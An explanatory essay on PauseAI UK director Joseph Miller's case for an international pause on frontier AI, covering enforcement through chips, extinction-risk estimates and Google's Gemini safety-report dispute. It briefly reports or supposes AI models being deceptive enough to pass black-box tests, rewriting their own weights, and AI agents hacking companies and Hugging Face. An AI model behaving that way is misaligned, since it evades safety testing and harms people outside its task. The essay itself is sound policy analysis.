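# Joseph Miller's case for pausing frontier AI and for public protest

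## Who is Joseph Miller, and what would the pause stop?

Joseph Miller is an AI safety researcher who directs PauseAI UK, the British chapter of an international protest and lobbying group. He wants governments to agree to halt development of the most powerful AI systems worldwide, because he thinks such systems could kill everyone and that the companies building them will not stop on their own. He also thinks ordinary people can make governments act by protesting in large enough numbers. He has made this case since 2023 in forum posts, talks and interviews, often to readers who share his worry but disagree with his solution.

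*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the training runs that produce them. *Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend. *Interpretability* is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. *Extinction risk* is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans. People state it either per model or over a period such as a decade, and the two are easy to confuse. A *pause*, in Miller's sense, is a halt to the development of more powerful frontier systems, under an agreement between governments. It has no set end date and would last until developers can build such systems safely.

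Miller studied mathematics and worked as a software engineer. According to PauseAI UK, in 2021 he built one of the first text-to-image websites, which gained over a million users in under six months. He has worried about where AI is heading since GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He later worked as a research engineer at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation whose page *Joseph Miller* lists a successful attack on the superhuman Go program KataGo among his publications. His interpretability work concerns circuits, small subnetworks that supposedly carry out one task each. Researchers test a circuit by disabling the rest of the model and measuring how much of the performance remains. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly trivial choices about how to disable the rest of the model can greatly change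 the scores. A much-studied circuit in GPT-2, which its discoverers had scored at 87 percent, had a median score well over 100 percent under another method.

The protests began in May 2023. Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that Alistair Stewart organised the first one outside Google DeepMind's London office and that the two of them were the only people there. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI that same year, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Since about mid-2025 Miller has spent most of his time on the UK chapter, whose marches now draw hundreds of people, alongside a doctorate at Oxford. OxTalks' *How to Pause AI Development* (2025) listed him as a speaker from Reuben College, Oxford, that November.

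### The proposal

The plan itself is short. Miller (2026), in *One Year of PauseAI UK*, gives it a few paragraphs in a June post that is mostly about the group's activities, strategy and finances. It goes roughly like this:

1. Countries agree to pause AI development worldwide and set up an international AI Safety Agency to regulate the pause.
2. The agency decides when developers can safely build more powerful systems.
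3. Any sufficiently large group of countries can veto the deployment of a superhuman AI system.
4. Until safe AI is technically feasible, the major powers enforce the agreement, because all of them have an interest in doing so. The narrow supply chain for AI chips makes this practicable.
5. Once someone solves alignment, the agency takes control of any superhuman AI before its deployment, and can use it to enforce the agreement from then on.

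Miller thinks countries that expect to miss out on the benefits of AI could use the veto to bargain, and democracies that fear an authoritarian government will turn AI on its own people could use it to hold out for a deployment that empowers citizens everywhere. But a bloc of authoritarian governments could also use the veto to block that deployment. Miller does not say how large a bloc must be to have a veto. If a small bloc is enough, the pause may never end, but requiring a large one would leave weaker countries unprotected.

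The fifth step is the strangest, because an agency that policed the world with superhuman AI would be more powerful than any government, and Miller describes no check on it apart from the veto. But he does want the technology eventually. In a 2024 forum comment, he said he was "very bullish" about an aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities) and thought that curing ageing was worth some risk. If humanity is going to build AGI at some point, somebody has to control it, and an international body is at least a defensible candidate.

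The pause would apply only to the most powerful systems. PauseAI's press statement *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*, for which Miller was the spokesman, exempts systems for specific, narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis. The exemption depends on a system's design rather than its use, so a general-purpose model that happens to read X-rays well would not qualify. A pause in development would not, on its own, switch off the chatbots that people already have.

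Miller devotes one sentence to enforcement, about how centralised the supply of AI chips is. He does not spell out the reasoning, which is familiar from the wider debate. Frontier training takes huge numbers of specialised chips. A few companies design them, one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines TSMC depends on. Governments that control these few points in the supply chain could count the chips, track them into data centres, inspect their use there, and refuse to supply countries that stay outside the treaty. Miller says that detailed policy writing is not PauseAI UK's comparative advantage and generally defers to other organisations, naming the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, for draft treaty texts and the specifics of enforcement.

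Miller also wants Britain to take a more modest step on its own, a law that would make developers liable for harms from AI. PauseAI UK campaigns for this law, which Miller calls the most useful legislation the country could realistically pass in the short term.

### What Miller left open in 2023

Miller was much more tentative three years earlier. In *The International PauseAI Protest*, written shortly before a PauseAI protest in seven countries, Miller, Elmore and joepio (2023) listed the "crucial considerations" on which the case for a pause depends. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI's American counterpart, and joepio is Meindertsma's forum name. Nearly all the considerations are questions, and they answer only one with any confidence. They say the risk from AI is clearly not acceptable if things carry on as they are, but they leave open whether a pause would lower it.

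Their first doubt is about *hardware overhang*. If labs stop training larger models but factories keep making chips, computing power accumulates. When the pause ends, or when somebody breaks it, a developer can train a model far beyond the previous best in a single step, before anyone has studied the models in between. If the available hardware grows by a factor *h* each year and algorithms become more efficient by a factor *g*, then after *t* years the largest possible training run is effectively (*h* × *g*)^*t* times as large as the last one before the pause. As an illustration, with *h* = 2 and *g* = 3, a three-year pause ends in a 216-fold jump. Miller and colleagues ask whether a sudden jump is much more dangerous than steady growth, and whether governments could pause hardware progress too. A treaty strong enough to track every chip might also limit chip production, which would reduce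 the overhang, though Miller does not make that argument in 2026.

How much an overhang matters depends on what alignment research needs. If it mostly needs time, and dangerous systems are close, the three authors think a pause might be worth the risk of an overhang. If researchers can only make progress by working with advanced models, a pause mostly wastes the extra time, and the jump when it ends could rush them through the period when their work would have mattered most. This is probably the most important disagreement among people who already accept that the danger is real, and the post does not resolve it.

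A pause on large training runs would not by itself stop people from finding more efficient training algorithms. The authors ask whether some institution could halt that kind of research while letting alignment research continue, and wonder whether it might be as simple as keeping certain papers out of the big machine-learning conferences. They also ask how much alignment research is dual-use, meaning that it makes models more capable as well as safer. The more of it is dual-use, the harder the institution's job would be.

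Open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run, leads the authors to ask whether inspectors could monitor small or scattered clusters of computers, and how long it would take before a single consumer device could train a system powerful enough to transform society. If the answer is a few years, a treaty aimed at giant data centres would soon stop being effective.

The remaining questions are political. Is any institution stable enough to run a global pause, and would that institution itself be dangerous? Could the United States use its power over the chip supply to impose a pause on everyone else? What should end the pause? They suggest that an indefinite pause that collapses in an unplanned way might be worse than one with arbitrary criteria for ending.

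By June 2026 Miller had filled in some of these gaps. An agency would decide when the pause ends, and the pause would be enforced through chips. But "when it is safe" is a weak criterion unless someone can say how the agency would know, which Miller and colleagues had themselves asked in 2023. The later post doesn't mention overhang, open-source models or algorithmic progress.

### Would other countries gain, and would the chips hold?

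The best-known objection in Britain came from Liz Kendall as Technology Secretary. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, Kendall (2026) called a pause a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. She argued that AI is now the source of both economic and military power, that the nations which master such a technology pull ahead, and that a country which retreats from it leaves others to exploit it at that country's expense.

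Miller replied that Kendall had attacked a policy nobody holds. "No serious advocate is calling for Britain to shut down its AI industry unilaterally," he said in the PauseAI statement. He wanted an international agreement, and he expected Britain, which hosted the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, to lead the effort. In 2024 he had already urged Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to call for a worldwide pause enforced by governments, and said it could do so while still competing. But PauseAI has also said on its website that individual countries can and should adopt the measure right now. On any ordinary reading that is a unilateral pause, so Kendall's interpretation had some basis.

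Miller's reply works as an answer to the speech, but it does not show that other governments would sign. He argues in his post that enforcement is in every major power's interest for as long as nobody can build safe AI, but this depends on how large the risk is thought to be. A government that thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand and the military advantage is enormous has good reason to stay out, or to sign and cheat. Kendall herself described rival countries rushing to build each new technology first. In Westminster, more than 70 parliamentarians were pressing the Labour politician Andy Burnham to support international safeguards on superintelligence by September, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). But Washington and Beijing would have to agree too, and Miller doesn't explain in his post how Britain would persuade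 them.

Kendall's speech unexpectedly provides some of the best evidence that a pause is enforceable. By her figures, five companies control 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from around 60 percent a year earlier, so inspectors would have few companies to monitor. But the speech also contains reasons to expect more chip suppliers, each of which a treaty would have to cover. Kendall noted that China has invested billions in semiconductors to catch up, and she announced a plan to help British firms win a share of the AI chip market.

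Daniel Tan, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a more technical objection. He pointed out that PauseAI started when labs improved their models mainly by spending more computing power on training, and that its plan seems to assume that stopping bigger training runs stops more advanced AI. But gains increasingly come from inference, the computing a model uses when it runs, and anyone with enough chips to run queries can get them. Miller replied in one sentence that, off the cuff, he did not think this massively changed things for PauseAI, but he would need to think about it.

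He may well be right, though he did not say why. Tan's point is a serious problem for a rule about the size of training runs. It is less serious for a rule about chips, since the same chips do both jobs and whoever controls them can in principle limit either. But the two uses are hard to tell apart, because a data centre that is getting new abilities out of an existing model looks, from outside, a lot like one that is answering millions of customers.

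Algorithms are the harder problem for a pause. In 2023, Miller and colleagues asked how much of AI's progress comes from extra spending, better hardware and better algorithms. The larger the share from algorithms, the sooner a limit on the size of training runs would stop holding back progress.

If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, the best model that a developer can legally train under a fixed cap improves as though the cap had risen by a factor of *g*^*t* after *t* years. With *g* = 3 again, that is 27-fold in three years with no extra chips. To keep capabilities constant, the agency would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, and each cut would bring smaller clusters into scope, which are harder to find. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in a little over six years. A pause that works only by limiting large training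 runs would therefore hold capabilities back for some years, but not indefinitely.

Still, people need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Tight control of chips would slow algorithmic progress too, so *g* would fall during a pause. But the agency would then have to ration research computing in general, including what alignment researchers use, and decide whose experiments may go ahead.

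## How likely does Miller think extinction is, and what risk would be acceptable?

The case for a pause depends heavily on how large the risk is, because a government that thinks the danger is tiny has no reason to join. In spring 2024, Miller wrote a forum post explaining why he was doing PauseAI. He believed OpenAI was probably starting to train GPT-5. He thought the model was very unlikely to end the world, but guessed it was more likely to kill him than an asteroid, a supervolcano, a plane crash or a brain tumour.

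### The argument from unpredictability

Miller's reason was that developers know very little about what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. They can fairly accurately predict its cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The loss on each word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and developers average this over a huge number of words. The average falls along a smooth curve as they add computing power, so they can extend the curve to a model that does not exist yet. Miller thought they could predict "pretty much nothing else". A slightly lower loss might mean that the model writes slightly better prose or that it can now do AI research.

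Miller could not rule out that the gap between GPT-4 and superhuman AI was quite small. He also could not rule out that GPT-5 would be so good at interpretability that it could improve itself by rewriting its own weights, the numbers that determine a network's behaviour. When a reader found the second scenario odd, Miller explained that he imagined OpenAI deliberately giving the model access to its weights to see what happened. He agreed that the model would more likely just speed up ordinary machine-learning research. In another comment, collected on the forum page *Joseph Miller*, he argued that self-improvement should start eventually, because nothing fundamental prevents it and it would help with any task. Nobody knows whether it will start before or after AI transforms the world, and he thought it absurd to gamble humanity's future on the answer.

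Miller thought GPT-5 could plausibly be devious enough to get past all black-box tests, which look only at a model's outputs, so testing before release might not catch a dangerous model. Testing might also come too late, since once training ends the dangerous system would already exist and its developers would be running it. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has a similar worry in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026). He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all at about 50 per cent.

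This is a good argument against being confident that a new model is safe, but a much weaker one for any particular estimate of the risk. Not knowing what a model will do is compatible with a risk of one in a hundred or one in a million. Miller called his own figure a guess and did not derive it from anything.

### One in 10,000

A commenter on Miller's post asked what level of risk would make him willing to unpause. Miller answered that, because AI also has benefits, he could accept a risk of about 1 in 10,000 that any new GPT model would wipe out humanity. That was also roughly his guess for GPT-5, so he would have accepted releasing that model and then pausing. This is hard to reconcile with the post, where he called it a significant milestone of failure that people were taking such gambles at all.

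Measured against one in 10,000, Miller's comparison with brain tumours is right for a single year but wrong over a lifetime. Brain tumours kill fewer than 10 in 100,000 British people in a typical year, and the rate is far lower among people of Miller's age. The lifetime chance of dying from one is several in a thousand.

One commenter, Ted, found the threshold "wild". With 8 billion people alive, a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. Another commenter, Richard, replied that any choice between risks to the whole world involves enormous numbers of lives, so the 800,000 figure isn't very informative. That seems right, but it only means that the benefits must be enormous too to justify the risk.

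Someone else in the thread thought even 800,000 was far too low, because it left out disasters that kill many people but not everyone. He assumed that deaths from GPT-5 would follow the same heavy-tailed distribution as deaths in wars, and got an expected toll of 67.6 million. This calculation is no reason to worry, because the distribution he used has a minimum, here 25.3 million deaths, so he had assumed that GPT-5 would kill at least that many people.

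The threshold applies to each model, so the total risk grows with each new model. If ten models each carry a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of extinction is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10, or about 0.1 per cent, which amounts to about 8 million expected deaths.

Accepting a 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction, or 800,000 expected deaths, looks less strange given Miller's hope that AI will cure ageing. About 60 million people die every year, so 800,000 deaths is roughly five days' worth. If a model brought the end of ageing and most disease forward by even a couple of weeks, it would save more people now alive than the risk would be expected to kill, though it's hard to believe that any single release would do that. This calculation also leaves out future generations. Miller described his preferences as vaguely total utilitarian, meaning that he cares about the total wellbeing of everyone who will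 ever live, and he expected a reduction in extinction risk to outweigh almost any gain over the next thousand years. By that standard, a 1-in-10,000 risk looks too high, at least if waiting a few years would make the model safer.

He also hoped that AI could reduce other risks to humanity. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which include 1 in 30 for an engineered pandemic, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for AI itself. If AI halved the pandemic risk, it would remove about 1.7 percentage points, as much as 170 models at Miller's threshold would add. By this comparison his threshold is strict, and he said he would accept a higher one if there were a concrete plan for using AI this way. But he thought AI progress would more likely increase the danger from pandemics and other man-made threats before decreasing it.

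Others put much more weight on the benefits. The forum post *Why I'm not doing PauseAI* starts from the position that AI already improves people's lives, so its continued progress is in our interest by default. Barnett, who often comments on the same forum as Miller, argues that if AGI is delayed by many years, members of his family could die before medical breakthroughs arrive. He finds the case for moving quickly, with adequate safety measures, much clearer than the speculative long-term case for delay.

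About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. On the very generous assumption that AGI would end death as soon as it arrived, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to save more living people than would die during the delay. A ten-year pause would have to cut it by more than 7.5 points, which is impossible if the total risk is 5 per cent and quite plausible if it is 20. Giving weight to future people makes a long pause much easier to justify. Either way, the calculation depends on the total risk over the coming years, which Miller's figure for GPT-5 does not give.

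### "Somewhat optimistic"

Miller came closer to giving an estimate in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had just resigned with a public warning about extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then discovered that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, and sometimes far higher. At a protest outside Downing Street, Miller told Foot: "If we don't pause, 10 per cent is somewhat optimistic."

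Miller may have become more worried since 2024, but the thousandfold rise from 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 10 doesn't show that he has. The first number is for one model, and the second is for a whole period in which developers will release many, each more capable than the last. If the models carry risks *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the total is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…, and it depends mostly on the later ones. Suppose that GPT-5 had a risk of 1 in 10,000 and that each of the next three models was ten times as dangerous as the one before. The total for all four would be 11 per cent. Somebody could have believed this in 2024 and still believe it now. Miller had, after all, cited Ord's 1 in 10 for AI in the same comment as his 1 in 10,000, without objecting to it.

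The period the estimate covers is also unclear. Foot describes the 10 per cent as the chance of extinction by the end of the decade. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports a similar figure from an Anthropic safety researcher, but for the next ten years. Spread evenly, a 10 per cent risk is about 1 per cent a year over ten years, but about 2.4 per cent a year if the period ends with 2030.

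Miller's figure is also conditional. He told Foot that he did not think humanity would go extinct, because he expected people to realise how dangerous AI is and stop. So his overall estimate depends on how likely he thinks a pause is. If, for example, he thought the risk was 15 per cent without a pause and zero with one, and that a pause was 70 per cent likely, his overall estimate would be 4.5 per cent. He has given no such breakdown, but one person could easily believe both that we will probably be fine and that the risk without a pause is more than one in ten.

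Miller is not at the extreme among people who worry about AI professionally. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that developers would make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By November he was on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, and had said there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that within a year AI misalignment would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to go about life normally. His estimate covers a much shorter period than Miller's and a much broader set of outcomes.

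Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the extinction story something the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Wilkins asks why Christiano, if he believes his own numbers, isn't ripping the wires out of the walls. Miller told Foot that it was understandable for people to suspect a marketing stunt, and that he wished it were a hoax, but that many of the world's top scientists agree about the risk. I don't think marketing can be the full explanation, since Coxon's warning came with a resignation. The sceptics have a stronger case against the numbers, because there is no record of past cases to calculate them from and people who work on AI risk hear each other's estimates all the time.

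### The argument from chatbots

In a January 2026 essay, Miller (2026) relied more on harms that have already happened than on what nobody can predict. He began with Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of conversations with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. Nobody at the company wanted this. Miller argued that lawsuits, bad publicity and regulatory attention have given AI companies strong reasons to stop their products harming users, and that they have hired large numbers of researchers to do it. Yet chatbots still encourage suicide, form sexual relationships with children and trigger psychotic episodes. He concluded that the companies face a hard scientific problem they have not solved, and asked what hope they have of controlling an AI more capable than any human.

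He cited a 2023 survey of more than 2,000 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent, and said that we must not accept this. (The survey question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, so the figure for extinction alone may be lower.)

The premise about incentives is the weakest. A company that sells companionship earns more when users get attached to its chatbot, and it may have put safety second. Miller said that the failures were not "just" negligence, so negligence may explain some of them. A liability law of the kind he wants in Britain might fix those without a pause.

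Miller wrote that the "same flaws" could cause a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, but the case of Setzer alone cannot show that the flaws are the same. A chatbot that responds terribly to a suicidal teenager may simply have failed to understand the situation, and more capable models should understand such situations better. Greater capability makes the problem worse, however, when a system understands perfectly well what people want and does something else.

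Still, the case shows that companies release models whose behaviour they cannot guarantee. When a chatbot fails in one conversation out of a million, the result is a tragedy for one family. If a system were powerful enough to do irreversible damage, a single failure might cause it, so developers would need far greater reliability than they have achieved.

Events in 2026 offer evidence for and against Miller's view. Foot mentions high-profile stories about rogue AI agents hacking companies. These look much more like the failures Miller fears than a badly behaved chatbot does, and misunderstanding is a less natural explanation for them. PauseAI said in its reply to Kendall that the problem of making advanced AI reliably do what its operators intend "remains unsolved". On the other hand, OpenAI has released GPT-5 and GPT-6, and people use far more capable models than Character.AI's every day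 without losing control of them. If control got steadily harder with every gain in capability, one might have expected much worse by now. Miller's argument therefore gives a good reason to distrust assurances of safety, but it falls far short of justifying a figure like 10 per cent.

### Pause now or later?

Some readers who disagreed with Miller in 2024 thought he was calling for a pause too early. A commenter called Matthew said, off the cuff, that he would be OK with pausing if the chance of doom from AI was greater than one in three. That is more than 300 times even the 0.1 per cent that Miller's threshold allows over ten models. But Matthew doubted that the level of risk was the right thing to look at. He thought the decision should depend on how much a pause would improve the outcome, and that a pause would probably do more good during AI takeoff, when systems are improving very fast,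 than before it. He also objected that "doom" covers very different outcomes. He minded humans slowly losing influence and dying out in some far-future accident much less than AIs overthrowing our institutions and committing genocide.

Another commenter believed a pause would increase the danger. He feared that a hobbyist would find a far more efficient way to train AI, and he wanted the big labs to build defences first. Someone replied that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, so an ordinary hobbyist would need algorithms a thousand or ten thousand times as efficient. At the threefold yearly gain used as an illustration earlier, that would take six to nine years, which is reassuring only if the pause is short.

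A third reader doubted that GPT-5 would be close to superhuman or extremely good at interpretability. He thought such abilities were several years away, which was an important reason he did not yet advocate a pause. Miller replied, "I also doubt it, but I am not 1 in 10,000 confident." He added that the important question was whether GPT-6 would pose an unacceptable risk, and that the protests were mainly meant to build momentum for later.

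Pausing later would give researchers more advanced models to study, but someone would have to recognise when to pause. If Miller is right that developers cannot predict what a model will do, and that the danger may begin when training ends, they could easily start a training run that they should have stopped. I think this is the best use of his unpredictability argument, because it holds even if the risk from any given model is small.

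Campaigning for a pause too early could make later campaigns harder. The forum post *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues that even a 5 per cent risk can justify a pause. In response, one commenter imagined a massive campaign to stop GPT-5 on the grounds that it might kill everyone. The campaign fails, nothing terrible happens, and the same thing happens with GPT-6 and GPT-7. By the time a truly dangerous model arrives, the idea of pausing is widely ridiculed.

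GPT-5 and GPT-6 have come out, and PauseAI UK has not become a laughing stock. It gained tens of thousands of sign-ups in September 2026. Miller had said in advance that GPT-5 would very probably be fine, so its safe release did not prove him wrong. The reader who doubted that GPT-5 would be close to superhuman was right. But one uneventful release is very weak evidence about the size of the risk. If the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000, we had a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving GPT-5, and if it was 1 in 100, we had a 99 per cent chance, so our survival should barely change anyone's mind about which estimate was right.

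## Why does Miller not leave safety to the AI companies and the researchers inside them?

Miller thinks a treaty is needed because competition leads AI companies to break their safety promises, and because worried employees rarely change what their company does. The companies do talk openly about the danger of extinction and employ many of the people who study it, and most of the big ones signed a set of safety promises in 2024. Miller's main example of a broken promise is Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

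### What Google signed, and what it did

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including Google agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which have no legal force. In the text that the policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, the companies undertake to:

- assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", for instance by independent testers or their home governments (paragraph I);
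- be open about how they carry out the commitments, unless openness would increase the risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit (paragraph VII);
- explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks (paragraph VIII).

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. In 2023 the company had promised the White House that it would publish one with every major release that beat the state of the art (Fortune, 2025), and Google said this model did so by "meaningful margins". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, said the release was "experimental". She added that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card (a summary of what a model can do and how its developer tested it) at the full launch. But days earlier Google had given the model to all of its free users, hundreds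 of millions of people.

The model card appeared 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document, which reported that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking, though not yet to a dangerous level. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them, and Google had not answered Fortune's question about whether they included the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models.

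PauseAI UK then organised an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, and gave it to TIME before publishing it on 29 August. The *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused the company of a "troubling breach of trust". It asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to say who had tested each model and when. Sixty-three politicians signed. Miller later called them members of the UK Parliament, but 27 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and only 14 were MPs.

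Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. A spokesperson told TIME that the company's models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by AISI. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers. It then acknowledged that AISI had received the model only after the public release.

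### Did Google break its word?

In the January 2026 essay that opens with the chatbot case, Miller writes of Google's insistence that it had honoured its commitments, "It hadn't." He describes the Seoul agreement as a commitment to give safety institutes access to new models before deployment. The text contains no such commitment, only that companies "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". It also defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. DeepMind is in London, but Google signed the agreement, so the home government is that of the United States. Google could therefore make AISI wait for access and still comply with paragraph I, as long as it had assessed the risks itself, which it says it did.

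PauseAI was more careful than Miller about this. Its background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, says that Google broke the spirit of paragraph I but alleges an explicit violation only of paragraph VIII.

The charge under paragraph VIII is much stronger. For five months Google published one document after another without saying whether any government had tested the model. A lawyer for Google could point out that the paragraph sets no deadline and may only require a general account of the company's process. But the promise is worth nothing if a company can explain itself whenever it likes. The exception for commercial secrets doesn't help Google much either, since Google named the testers once TIME was about to publish. On an ordinary reading, Google broke paragraph VIII until August and then mostly complied under pressure.

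Its reply to TIME was also misleading. It called testing by AISI "part of our development process", but AISI tested the model in the weeks after hundreds of millions of people got it. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory of the letter, compared this to a carmaker asking the public for feedback on when the brakes fail.

Some people who worry about AI criticized the letter. One argued online that Google was at worst the third-best company at publishing test results, and that a deadline on release day would make safety teams rush. Others did do worse than Google. When TIME's story came out, Elon Musk's xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July. Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK was concerned about other companies too and had picked Google because it was nearby. A defender of the letter replied to the critic that the report's lateness mattered mainly as a sign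 that Google had not tested thoroughly before release.

The same critic said that most of the risk comes from models that companies use internally before release. This is a problem for Miller, who himself worries about what happens once training ends, because AISI could receive every model a month before release and still be too late to catch the danger.

Google did give AISI early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter, according to Miller. He calls this notable but does not say that the letter caused it. The letter may have caused it, but Google and AISI could have been negotiating already, or Google may have wanted to avoid more stories like TIME's. Comparing one model before the letter with one after it is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Miller also complains in his essay that Google released Gemini 3 before its safety report, so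 the politicians do not seem to have got the prompt reporting they asked for.

### Promises and competition

Miller told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that Britain needs real regulation instead. He blames competition, because a company that holds a model back for testing loses customers to one that doesn't. No law in Britain or the United States lets a safety institute stop a release. He says Anthropic waited for outside evaluation of an upgraded Claude model in late 2024, but evaluated Claude Opus 4.6 only internally in early 2026.

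One of Miller's examples is a clause in OpenAI's internal policy under which, as he quotes it, the company "might release a high-risk model if a competitor has already released something similar". This does not necessarily conflict with the commitments OpenAI signed in Seoul. The companies there promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it says so publicly.

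One such clause may do little harm, but if every company had one and used it, the industry would be only as careful as its least careful member. Suppose that each of five companies independently has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a high-risk model in some period. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent, and the other four could then invoke their clauses. If they always did, each company's chance of being careful would fall from 90 per cent to about 59 per cent.

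People who have worked inside the companies describe the same pressure. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would do them too much harm. He pointed to an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and thought Anthropic had avoided one as severe partly through luck.

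The promises still had some use. They gave the politicians a commitment they could accuse Google of breaking, and without them Google might never have named its testers. Governments can also fail to follow through. While campaigning in 2024, Peter Kyle said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, when he was Technology Secretary, the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI, partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration. Miller wants to move responsibility from companies to governments, but the delay suggests that governments face competitive pressure too.

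The Gemini case is a good argument for a legal duty to let AISI test models before release, which is roughly what Miller asks for in the essay, but a weak one for a worldwide pause. Hassabis has since moved a long way towards compulsory testing. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that in July 2026 he proposed an American body with the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown if dangers mount. Companies would share new models with it 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, a rule that would have prevented the letter if Google had followed it in 2025.

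In his 2024 post on why he was doing PauseAI, Miller also wrote that OpenAI had just told the British government it would not get GPT-5 for testing before release. He took this as proof of how little the company feared regulation. On 17 May he added a note saying that the claim about GPT-5 was probably false.

### Can safety-minded staff change a company?

Anthropic is the obvious test of whether to leave safety to the companies, because people worried about AI risk founded it and many such people work there. Before it released its first Claude model, Miller wrote a forum post titled *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*. He later deleted most of it and said he didn't like it either, but somebody needed to raise the subject. In forum comments that survive, he asked what a public release was for. He thought it would only intensify the race, and that if Anthropic simply wanted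 money for safety research, it should say so. One reader suspected Anthropic's staff were already thinking about this. Another disliked the post but wanted someone to write a fuller version, because newcomers to AI safety tended to trust Anthropic by default.

Miller was harsher when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. In *Anthropic Announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, Miller (2024) took the launch as more evidence that filling a company with effective altruists "seems to make very little difference" to its decisions. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members work on AI risk.) A commenter, Mjreard, gave the standard defence that Anthropic wants to be a serious player in the industry so that other companies and governments will adopt its safety practices, and that a serious player has to sell good products.

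Miller called this reasonable but thought it assumed that trying a bit harder at safety makes much difference. If alignment is very hard, he argued, Anthropic's AI is as likely to kill everyone as any other company's. And if cautious leaders must make the same decisions as reckless ones to stay in the lead, their caution hardly matters. He thought Anthropic should at least try to agree on a slowdown with its rivals and warn the public that AI might soon automate all office jobs. Mjreard replied that loudly advocating a pause is a poor way to attract investors, which seems to support Miller's point that competition limits what cautious companies can do.

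Some evidence favours Anthropic. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a forum post from the same period, argues that the launch probably did not make OpenAI release anything sooner, and that competition from Anthropic had improved OpenAI's safety commitments. Two months later, the companies in Seoul promised to publish frameworks with risk thresholds, much like the one Anthropic already had. Anthropic had hoped other companies would copy its practice, but the policy they copied is voluntary and has the weaknesses that Google's case exposed.

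OpenAI's record is worse. In his 2024 post, Miller wrote that the number of safety researchers there was falling rapidly. A reader objected that his links showed only two departures. Miller agreed that he had exaggerated slightly, but counted five in under six months. Then Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman AI, left as well, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after launching it. A commenter following the argument then accepted Miller's claim. He had also learned that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised, and he cut his estimate of the company's core safety work by more than half.

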